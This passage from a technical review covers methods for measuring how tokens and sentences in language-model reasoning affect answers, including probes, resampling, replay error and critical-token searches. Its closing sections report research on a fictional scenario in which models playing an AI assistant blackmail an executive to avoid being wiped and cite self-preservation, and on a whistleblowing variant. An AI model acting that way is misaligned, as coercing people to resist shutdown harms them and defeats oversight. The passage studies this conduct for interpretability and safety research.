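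A bigger concern is that the probes' training and test positions apparently came from the same texts. Neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by recognising the passage a position comes from. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on new questions with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes that read a single token performed close to chance, while attention probes, which learn how to combine the vectors of all tokens so far, worked well.

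These two kinds of probe also predict different things. Boppana and colleagues predicted the current run's answer, while Zur and colleagues predicted the distribution over many reruns, a distinction that *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes explicit. When the software samples tokens, even a perfect probe can't reliably predict the current run's answer before a fork, because the random draw hasn't happened yet.

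Probes have so far failed to find the point where a solution goes wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning of Qwen3 models into steps of at least 400 tokens and used resampling to find the step after which the models almost never recovered. No single probe located this step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the text alone. The task may be partly impossible, because identifying the step depends on whether the model recovers in text it has not yet written.

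### Does an abrupt shift mean that the model decided there?

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may settle their output one token at a time, whereas people usually plan ahead to some degree. Where continuations from the same prefix reach different answers, part of this follows from the method, because neither the prefix nor the internal state it determines can have fixed the answer. In the HotpotQA example, the answer Mia Sara can't have been fixed before GPT-3.5 named her.

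But a fork shows only when the answer was settled, and the model may have represented the possible answers long before that. It may have computed the probabilities of "Mia" and "Robin" from information it stored many tokens earlier, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" at the start of a line.

On four questions, Zur and colleagues added a steering vector that pushed Llama-3.2-3B towards a chosen answer. In their main example, the vector for "3% profit" often worked until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and almost never afterwards. They conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. After token 114, however, the text already contained the word "loss", which could explain the failure without any separate internal commitment by the model.

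An outcome distribution that never shifts is also ambiguous. The model may have known the answer from the start, or it may have needed the reasoning but would have reached the same answer by any route. Boppana and colleagues' probes can help distinguish these cases. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe assigned at least 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer throughout the reasoning in 215 of 522 texts. On harder science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually, so the model seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote.

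The wording is a poor guide to when a shift happens. Remarks such as "wait", sudden realisations and changes of approach were about twice as common per step in the texts where the probe was less confident. But they did not consistently come before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, and the pattern differed between models and question sets. A shift can also be reversed. In *Cliff Tokens*, 32% of the solutions with a cliff still ended with the correct answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

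## How reliable is a measurement of one token's effect?

Measuring a token's effect by replacing it has two sources of error. The continuations are random draws, so a small sample can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. Rounding differences in the replay can change the result even when the random draws stay the same.

### Sampling error

Call the continuations after the original token one arm and those after its replacement the other. If the true success rates are *p* and *p′*, and each arm has *K* independent continuations, the standard error of the measured difference is

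$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}+\frac{p'(1-p')}{K}}$$

When both arms have a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.35 with four continuations per arm and 0.07 with 100. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 390 continuations per arm. The standard error is smaller when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails; at 90% success, it is 0.21 with four continuations per arm.

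Suppose replacing "seven" with "7" has no effect, and half of all continuations succeed either way. With four continuations per arm, the measured effect is exactly zero only 27% of the time, and it is at least 0.5 in either direction 29% of the time. Effects this large occur 8% of the time with eight continuations per arm and 0.7% with 16.

Some training methods rely on small samples of this kind. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimate how much each reasoning step helped by sampling nine continuations from every step. The share of correct answers is the step's value, and the change in value from one step to the next is the credit:

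$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here *s* is the text so far, each *η* is a continuation, and *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With nine continuations per step and a 50% chance of success, the credit has a standard error of 0.24. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked their values against estimates from 256 continuations per step, and 70% to 90% were within 0.05. An estimate from nine samples can't be that accurate at middling success rates, so the model must have been almost certain to succeed or fail at most steps. Training also averages over many steps, which cancels much of the error. Even so, raising *K* from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the trained model.

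This credit differs from the effect of replacing the token. Suppose the model writes "seven" with probability 0.8 and "eight" otherwise, and succeeds only when it writes "seven". The effect of "seven" compared with "eight" is 1, but its credit in VinePPO is 0.2, because the success rate was already 0.8 before the model wrote it. Zhang (2026) therefore asks researchers, in a survey of such methods titled *From Reasoning to Agentic*, to state what they are comparing a token with.

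### Giving both arms the same random draws

A researcher can remove some of the luck by using the same random numbers in both arms. For the outcomes *X* and *Y* of two paired continuations,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

If the same draws tend to make both continuations succeed or both fail, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. The expected difference doesn't change, because each arm on its own is still an ordinary random sample. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared models this way and needed up to 75% fewer samples. With equal variances, a reduction that large requires a correlation of 0.75 between the paired outcomes. They gave different models the same prompt, so the reduction could be quite different for one model with two prefixes.

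Reusing the seed may not reproduce the same random draws. If the software restarts partway through a text with the original seed, it uses the generator's first numbers for tokens in the middle, which were originally sampled with later ones. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid this by saving the generator's state at every position. They combine this with the Gumbel-max method described earlier, which adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total.

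One test changed a captain's name in a story from Lyra to Maeve. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. Reusing the original draws kept it the same for longer, but the plot still changed. Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had watched her treasure fade away. Across answers to 2,000 user questions, reusing the original draws also kept the text closer to the original wording than new draws did.

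After a token is replaced, generating the rest of the text with new random draws shows how often each outcome follows, while reusing the original draws shows what this particular run would have become. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in calling the first an intervention and the second a counterfactual.

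A counterfactual depends on the sampling method as well as on the model. Suppose the model gives "odd" and "prime" a probability of 50% each, both before and after the replacement. One sampler always picks "odd" when the random number is below 0.5, so replaying with the same number gives the same word. Another reverses this rule after the replacement, so the word always changes. Both samplers draw correctly from the model's distribution, so the distribution alone can't determine which counterfactual is right. Gumbel-max can change the token only if another token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. This convention is reasonable, but Chatzi and colleagues cite work arguing that it doesn't suit every application. The average effect over many seeds doesn't depend on the convention.

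*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how both approaches can mislead, using an artificial chain of random steps that each produce 0 or 1. A retrieval step produces a value, and an execution step copies it 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values. A step before the retrieval has no effect on anything. In the run that Mahale examines, both values are 1, so the outcome is 1.

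If the researcher changes the irrelevant step and resamples everything after it, the expected outcome falls to 0.5, just as it does when the researcher changes the retrieval. This happens because the researcher is comparing an average of new samples with a single lucky run. A researcher can make the same mistake with a language model by resampling after the replacement but comparing the results with the original text. Resampling after both the original and the replacement avoids this mistake.

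With the original draws, changing the irrelevant step has exactly zero effect. But changing the retrieval also has zero effect in the one run in ten where the execution step reverses the value, because one value rises as the other falls. So zero effect under one set of draws doesn't show that a token is irrelevant.

Shared draws also help less as the two texts diverge. Using artificial distributions rather than a language model's, Mahale calculated how often two arms pick the same token when one shared random number selects from each distribution. At a total variation of 0.18, the arms would agree 82% of the time under the best possible method, but they agreed only 0.4% to 63% of the time with one shared number. Agreement was lowest with large vocabularies, because moving probability between two tokens shifts the boundaries of all the tokens listed between them. Gumbel-max avoids this problem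 by giving each token its own random number.

### Methods that search for critical tokens

Many researchers want to find the few tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds, often to train on them. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, sampled 64 continuations after every token of incorrect mathematics solutions. They call a token critical if it is the first after which no continuation succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In their main example, the critical token is "owed", and the model does much better if it writes "paid" instead.

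They found a token that met both conditions in 199 of 200 solutions. This is partly expected, because the success rate has to reach zero by the time the model has written a wrong final answer. Their replacement test is stronger evidence. When they made the model write a different token at that point, about 30% of continuations were correct. The original sample's zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, so bad luck can't explain the improvement.

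It is less certain that they found the exact token. If 3% of continuations still succeed after a token, a sample of 64 contains no successes 14% of the time, so the rule can stop too early. In 65% of the solutions to school problems and 87% of those to harder ones, the critical token also differed from the one human annotators marked as the error, though a token can make failure almost certain without being a mistake itself.

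The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that keeps splitting a solution into shorter segments wherever the success rate changes by more than a threshold, until it reaches single tokens. This search can miss tokens whose effects cancel within a segment. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from correct solutions, tries the most likely alternatives to each token, and continues each one with greedy decoding. A token counts as critical if every alternative leads to a wrong answer. Greedy decoding removes sampling error, but each alternative is judged by a single continuation, which a near-tie between two candidate tokens can change.

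These methods need continuations from the middle of a text and usually produce them by re-feeding, which relies on the VinePPO premise quoted in the first section. According to Matteson, none of the earlier token-credit methods checked this premise against the state the model had actually been in.

### Matteson's three passes

Matteson measured how much re-feeding changes a token's credit. The credit is the estimate from the first section, with the token replaced by the model's most likely alternative. The problems came from GSM8K, and the model generated eight solutions to each at temperature 0.7.

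Matteson tested only tokens with a margin below 1.0, where the most likely token was less than 2.7 times as likely as the second most likely. At these positions, the model could easily have written something else. The study used at most five such tokens per solution, starting with the earliest.

For each token, Matteson estimated the credit three times:

- The resumed pass continued from the cache that the model had built while writing the solution. The server's own records confirmed this for every token in the runs that logged it.
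- The repeat pass sent exactly the same requests again. Its disagreement with the resumed pass is the replica floor.
- The re-fed pass sent them once more after clearing the cache.

All three passes used the same random seeds, so new random draws can't explain a disagreement between them. But the two arms used different seeds from each other, so every estimate still contains the full sampling error.

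Matteson counted a disagreement when a token's credit had a different sign (positive, zero or negative) in the resumed pass than in the other pass. The percentages leave out tokens with zero credit in all three passes. The overlap columns, explained below, show how similar the selections of "critical" tokens were.

| Setting | Tokens counted | Re-fed disagrees | Repeat disagrees | Re-fed overlap | Repeat overlap |
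|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, *K* = 4 | 636 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *K* = 8 | 490 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *K* = 16 | 239 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one greedy continuation | 189 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, *K* = 4 | 373 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, *K* = 4 | 370 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
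| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant, *K* = 4 | 106 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ordinary kernels, re-feeding changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating did. Tokens from the same problem tend to behave alike, but the difference remained statistically significant in every setting when Matteson treated each problem, rather than each token, as one observation.

The counting method makes the difference look larger because it includes tokens that had non-zero credit only in the re-fed pass. In the main setting, re-feeding added 77 of the 636 tokens, while the repeat pass added only 18. Matteson also gives figures for tokens with non-zero credit in the resumed pass, where the excess is 7 to 21 points. In the runs with a published total, the table includes about half of the tested tokens, so the rates for all tested tokens are roughly half those in the table.

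### Why averages survive and selections don't

Most of the disagreements are changes to or from zero. With four continuations per arm, the credit can only be a multiple of 0.25. If three continuations succeed in each arm, the credit is zero. If a rounding difference then causes one of the three successes with the original token to fail, the credit becomes −0.25, which counts as a change of sign. Credit went from positive to negative, or the reverse, for only 0.5% to 6.2% of tokens with re-feeding and up to 5.9% with repetition.

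The margin at the tested token made almost no difference. In the main setting, re-feeding disagreed for 34.2% of tokens with a margin below 0.3 and 33.6% of the rest. The researcher fixes the tested token in both arms, so its margin no longer matters, but near-ties later in the continuations can still change the answer. This is consistent with the earlier finding that near-ties decide where two runs diverge.

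Averages over many tokens are much more reliable, because re-feeding raises some estimates and lowers others. The mean change in the main setting was −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to 0.006. This rules out a large systematic shift there, but still allows a decrease of 0.02, which would matter to someone looking for an average effect of that size. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train programming agents, notes that averaging reduces random replay error but can't remove a systematic shift. On this evidence, re-feeding is unlikely to have distorted VinePPO's training much.

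Selecting tokens by a threshold lacks this protection, because each token is accepted or rejected before the errors can cancel. Matteson selected every token with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction and compared the selections using Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of ten share eight tokens, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Re-feeding gave overlaps of 0.34 to 0.90 with the resumed selection, compared with 0.63 to 0.96 for the repeat pass. Where the selections differed, at least one of the two estimates was within one step (1/*K*) of the threshold. A finer estimate therefore helps, and the overlap was highest with 16 continuations.

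Matteson presents this threshold as an imitation of the critical-token methods, but those methods use a different rule. Lin and colleagues require zero successes in 64 continuations, which is less sensitive to a single changed answer. The overlap was 0.59 in the greedy setting, which is closer to the fine-tuning method. These results are a good reason to check both methods, but they don't show how many published critical tokens would change.

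At these sample sizes, the choice of seeds may matter more than the choice between resuming and re-feeding. If half of all continuations succeed in both arms, two estimates with *K* = 4 and new seeds would disagree in sign about 70% of the time, twice the 34% that Matteson found with re-feeding. The true figure for GSM8K is probably lower, since these models solve many of the problems almost every time. The replica floor and the repeat overlap of 0.84 both make a single estimate look more reliable than it is, because the repeat pass reused the seeds and so neither measure includes variation between seeds.

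This is why a threshold that rises with the sampling error, like the one Ko and colleagues use, is a better way to find critical tokens than a fixed threshold.

### Is the recomputed prefix responsible?

Matteson's three passes gave identical estimates for all 395 tokens tested when they used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else the server is processing. Of these tokens, 106 had non-zero credit. The short greedy texts generated after each token were also identical across passes. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the disagreements, because any caused by a mistake elsewhere in the procedure should have remained.

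Matteson's experiment doesn't show which part of the re-feeding procedure changed the order. Re-feeding recomputes the prefix, but the extra prefill also changes which requests the server processes together, and Matteson didn't test these effects separately. The passes always ran in the same order, and the experiment didn't include a second re-fed pass, so part of the excess could come from re-feeding being less repeatable than resuming.

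*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) fills much of this gap with a 14-billion-parameter model. The model writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. On 200 difficult science questions, Lorup stopped the model at the start of the merge and continued with greedy decoding from both the saved cache and a re-fed prefix. Every batch contained two copies of one question, so other requests couldn't affect the result.

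Resuming and re-feeding were each perfectly repeatable, but they often produced different text. In BF16, re-feeding changed 166 of the 200 continuations, 49 of the answers, and whether the answer was correct in 20 cases. Accuracy was similar, with 93 correct answers after resuming and 95 after re-feeding. In FP32, no continuation changed. Lorup then swapped the caches between the resumed and re-fed runs. In all 67 tested cases where the continuations differed, each run produced the text of the run whose cache it received. So recomputing the prefix alone can change the text, even when the batch stays the same, and a match between two re-fed runs doesn't show that either matches the original.

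These errors had affected Lorup's earlier argument, based on re-fed prefixes, that training was failing at the merge step. Lorup withdrew the argument after this comparison.

Without a saved cache, a researcher may still be able to recover the original state by feeding the tokens in one at a time. In Lorup's test, this reproduced the saved cache exactly in all 12 cases, on the same machine and with the same batch. This method is slower than prefill.

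Batch-invariant software also needs checking. Lorup tried vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which was still in beta, with a standard Qwen model. Running a prompt alone and in a pair gave the same tokens for only 7 of 10 prompts. Matteson's perfect result came from an older version of vLLM on a different type of GPU.

Both studies are narrow. Matteson used only school mathematics, two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4-mini, and chose tokens where the model was uncertain, so the rates don't apply to all tokens. Lorup used two versions of one specialised model. Matteson also develops thaw, a tool for saving and restoring a model's running state, which is a possible source of bias because the tool is more useful if re-feeding is unreliable. But the experiments didn't use thaw, the records are public, and Matteson's first recommendation is to use batch-invariant kernels, which make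 such a tool less necessary. Lorup's result also supports Matteson's.

To explain why one run ended as it did, a researcher needs the state that the model was in during that run. A researcher measuring how a token affects outcomes in general can re-feed the tokens instead of resuming that state, since the rounding errors are equally arbitrary either way, as long as the errors from re-feeding are small compared with the effect and don't favour one arm.

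### Which controls to apply, and in what order

Zhang's survey now cites Matteson and lists a replica floor among the minimum controls for studies that can't reproduce a state exactly. A full set of controls would be, in order:

1. Save the token IDs, sampling settings, software version and hardware type during the original run.
2. Before seeing any results, choose the replacement token, the number of continuations, the way of grading answers and any threshold. Decide as well whether the question is about this run or about the average effect.
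3. Use batch-invariant kernels for both the original run and the replay if possible, and test them by running the same prefix alone and in batches of different sizes. Otherwise, resume from the saved cache or rebuild it one token at a time.
4. Replay the unchanged prefix at least twice with the same seeds to find the replica floor. If re-feeding is the only practical method, compare it with resuming on a sample of prefixes, and repeat both.
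5. Resample both arms, with the same number of continuations in each. If the arms share random draws, tie the draws to token positions and check that this actually reduces the variance.
6. Repeat some of the measurements with new seeds to see the sampling error and the replay error together. Calculate the uncertainty of any average by problem, not by token.
7. If the aim is to find important tokens, select them with one set of continuations and measure their effects with another. Otherwise, the selection will favour tokens whose effects look large by chance.
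8. Report no effect smaller than the replica floor, a rule that Mahale also proposes. The floor has to be for the same quantity as the effect, because the floor for a single token is far too strict for an average over hundreds of them.

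## How much does one sentence of reasoning determine the answer?

Resampling after every token takes too much compute for long reasoning, so researchers often resample after every sentence instead. The solutions studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, so resampling by sentence requires about a thirtieth as many continuations.

Sentences are also easier to interpret than tokens or paragraphs. A sentence often corresponds to one reasoning step, such as a plan, a recalled fact or a calculation. A token like "by" means little on its own, and a paragraph may contain several steps. But a sentence-level result doesn't show which word mattered. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092, its error was a single token in a calculation, a 7 instead of a 3.

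### Three measures of importance

Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and picked ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, 20 in all, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. They left out the sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. About a third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 15.5% stated plans and 14% expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step.

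The oldest way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues tried a version in which they cut the text after a sentence, appended "Therefore, the final answer is", and collected 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers forced just before and just after it.

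Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning instead. Let *S*<sub>*i*</sub> be the sentence in question. In one set of continuations the model keeps *S*<sub>*i*</sub> and ends with an answer *A*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the other set it restarts just before *S*<sub>*i*</sub>, writes some new sentence *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, and ends with an answer *A′*<sub>*i*</sub>. This gives two measures:

$$I_{\text{resampling}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A'_i)\,\|\,p(A_i)\big),\qquad I_{\text{counterfactual}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A'_i\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_i)\big)$$

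The second formula counts only continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. An embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and the sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8.

The filter can change the measured importance a great deal. Suppose the model writes "Let me add the numbers first" 80% of the time, and 98% of continuations after this sentence answer "odd", compared with 50% after any other sentence. Without the filter, about 88% of the resampled continuations answer "odd", because most of them contain the same sentence again, and the importance is 0.11 nats. With the filter, the share is 50% and the importance is 1.27 nats. Repeats limit the measured effect just as a token's high probability limits how far writing it can shift the outcome. By this arithmetic, the unfiltered measure should usually underestimate the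 importance of sentences that the model keeps repeating, although Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate it.

KL divergence becomes infinite if an answer appears only when the sentence is replaced, so anyone who computes either measure from samples has to give every answer some small probability. Large values depend partly on how small that probability is.

### Why calculations score high on one measure and plans on another

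Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, while plans and expressions of doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern in counterfactual importance on the same ten problems.

The two results are compatible. If a researcher forces an answer before the model has done a long multiplication, the model has to guess. Once the product is in the text, the model can use it, so the forced answer changes. But if the researcher removes the product and lets the model continue, it usually repeats the multiplication and reaches the same answer, because it had already decided to multiply when it wrote the plan. Forced-answer importance therefore shows when the information needed for the answer first appears in the text, while counterfactual importance shows where the model might have taken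 a different course.

The filter may also artificially lower the scores of calculations. Embedding models tend to place two sentences close together if they differ only in a number. If the model recalculates a product and gets one digit wrong, the filter will probably discard the new sentence as a repeat, even though the wrong digit could change the answer. A filter that compared numbers separately would show how much of the gap between plans and calculations comes from this effect.

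Another weakness of the threshold is that it depends on the dataset. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. The same rule would give a different threshold on another set of problems and might identify different sentences as important.

Noise, by contrast, should raise the scores of calculations relative to plans, yet calculations still scored lower. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than ten replacements differ in meaning, which is more likely for calculations. A KL computed from samples is also too high on average, especially when there are few samples. If there are two possible answers and the sentence has no effect, the estimated KL averages about 0.01 with 100 continuations on each side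 of the comparison, and about 0.055 with 100 on one side and ten on the other.

### Counting the bits of a hexadecimal number

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has when written in binary. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a number's length doesn't include leading zeros.

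In the solution that Bogdan and colleagues examine, the model counts five digits in sentences 6 and 7, multiplies by four in sentence 8 and concludes "20 bits" in sentence 11. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The model suggests checking for a leading zero in sentence 12, and in sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits that takes. The share of correct answers then rises sharply, and sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the solution.

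Forcing an immediate answer at sentence 13 doesn't detect this turn, because the model has stated a plan but hasn't carried it out. The model writes "19 bits" only in sentence 41, after finding that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>.

Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote when it restarted at sentence 13. Two led to a correct answer. One proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the other proposed converting it step by step. The other three, including "Let me think about the conversion process", led to a wrong answer. The proposal to convert to decimal first means nearly the same as the original sentence, so counting it as a removal of sentence 13 would make that sentence look less important than it was. The filter is necessary to prevent this.

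Sentence 13 makes the correct answer much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. After reaching 19, the model writes that this conflicts with its earlier answer of 20, repeats the whole decimal conversion, and still hasn't chosen between the two answers in sentence 71. The continuations don't all give the correct answer until after sentence 73.

The same continuations can show how one sentence affects another. For a later sentence *F*, Bogdan and colleagues subtract two probabilities:

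$$I(S_i\to F)=P(F\text{ appears}\mid S_i\text{ kept})-P(F\text{ appears}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)$$

Here *F* "appears" if the continuation contains a sentence with a similarity to *F* of at least 0.8. One of the incorrect solutions is to a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a book from 1 to 488. The model missed one of the 4s and wrote a difference of 89 instead of 90. Writing this result made the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" 24 percentage points more likely. That remark made the model 32 points more likely to go through each step again. The model did check its work, but its final answer was still wrong.

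Smaller links are less certain. If 50 of the 100 replacements pass the filter, the standard error of such a difference can reach nine percentage points. Several of the published links from early plans to a later check are between 6 and 12 points, so some of them could be due to chance.

### Do plans matter most in other tasks?

Plans and doubts may matter most in mathematics because the choice of method often decides whether the model succeeds. In a five-day course project in 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same method to invented criminal cases that a model had to judge "guilty" or "innocent". In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the most important sentences mostly recalled facts. In one case, a defendant with 47 grams of cocaine claims that it was for personal use, but the law presumes an intent to sell above 28 grams. Such a case requires little planning, and the verdict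 depends on which facts the model considers and how it weighs them.

They also forced early verdicts from a smaller model and found that its leaning moved back and forth during its reasoning. It leaned strongly towards "guilty" after a sentence about the large quantity and the drug paraphernalia, then returned to near neutral after the next sentence mentioned the defendant's innocent explanation for the scale and bags. In some cases the forced verdict switched late in the reasoning.

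The prompt can also change which sentences matter. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on logic problems whose premises contradict real-world facts. With an ordinary prompt, the important sentences mostly recalled facts or expressed doubt. When the prompt included an instruction to first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, plans and calculations became the most important, and accuracy rose. The importance of a sentence type measured with one task and prompt may therefore not carry over to others.

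All these results come from problems with variable answers. If a model answers "odd" in every continuation, every sentence gets an importance of zero, even those the model needed to reach that answer. JeaniceK and colleagues generated 92 cases and mainly used the 18 in which the model gave each verdict at least three times in ten attempts. Bogdan and colleagues selected ten problems from 1,000. Their findings apply to problems near the limit of a model's ability, where a single sentence can change the answer most.

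The method also doesn't show how the model came to write the particular sentences in the original text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection and notes that resampling takes a lot of compute. Its own method keeps the original text fixed and measures how earlier parts affect the probability of later ones. This is closer to re-scoring, so it misses effects that occur through changes in wording.

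### When a removed idea comes back

When a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. The removed sentence will then seem unimportant, even if the idea was essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how hard it is to keep an idea out of the text and what happens when it stays out.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a blackmail scenario from Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company, and reads emails revealing that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival", so self-preservation seems to be the motive. Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B,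 and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Resilience is the number of times they have to intervene before an idea stays out:

1. Delete the sentence and everything after it, and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the deleted one.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (again the median), delete the text from that sentence on, let the model continue from there, and add one to the count.
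4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

Suppose researchers delete "I must prevent the wipe" and the model writes "I need to stop the shutdown" five sentences later. If nothing similar appears after another deletion, the resilience is 1. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, between about one and four rounds.

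Macar and colleagues then measure importance using only the continuations from which the idea is completely absent:

$$I_{++}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A'_i\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A_i)\big)$$

They call this counterfactual++ importance. All types of sentence scored similarly on the ordinary counterfactual measure, but on the new one, plans such as sending Kyle a threatening email stood out, while sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also barely changed the rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more like rationalisations than causes.

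The low scores are more convincing than the high ones. A continuation that never contains anything like "The plan is to threaten Kyle" is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever made the model take a different course, so part of the high score for plans follows from how the score is defined. The same selection should exaggerate the effect of self-preservation, since continuations that never mention survival probably include more in which the model accepts the shutdown, but the outcomes hardly differed.

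However, the exact values mean little, because with 100 continuations on each side, sampling error alone usually produces a KL of about 0.01 or more unless nearly all continuations end the same way. Values of 0.001 to 0.003 probably come from pooling many continuations or from smoothing, and are not a detectable effect.

The result also concerns sentences about survival, not the motive to survive. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt, so the model can respond to the threat without restating it. Sentences such as "The board has decided to decommission me at 5pm today" counted as statements of urgency, a separate category from survival. A model might also represent a goal internally without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with a planned rhyme. Macar and colleagues call the result suggestive, not definitive, for similar reasons.

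### Sentences the model would have written itself

Researchers often test the role of a reasoning step by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point, and on-policy otherwise. To make an on-policy edit, they have the model write many next sentences from the same prefix and keep those with the intended meaning.

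They inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail. In each one, the model expresses doubt, raises an ethical concern, questions the approach, considers the consequences, suggests an alternative or pauses to think. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different context. They also tested a whistleblowing scenario. In both scenarios, off-policy edits mostly had effects close to zero. On-policy edits had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

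They also rated whether the text immediately after each inserted sentence ignored it, merely acknowledged it or changed the plan. The table gives the share of continuations that ignored the sentence and the share that changed the plan, with a comparison from mathematics.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed | Mathematics: ignored / changed |
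|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Same model, same context | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones, but it changed its plan only slightly more often after on-policy sentences. Its immediate reaction therefore doesn't explain the large difference in outcomes. After an off-policy edit, the model may change direction for a sentence or two, then return to its original plan.

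In mathematics, the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least, so off-policy edits are not always weaker. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a doubt about a strategy does.

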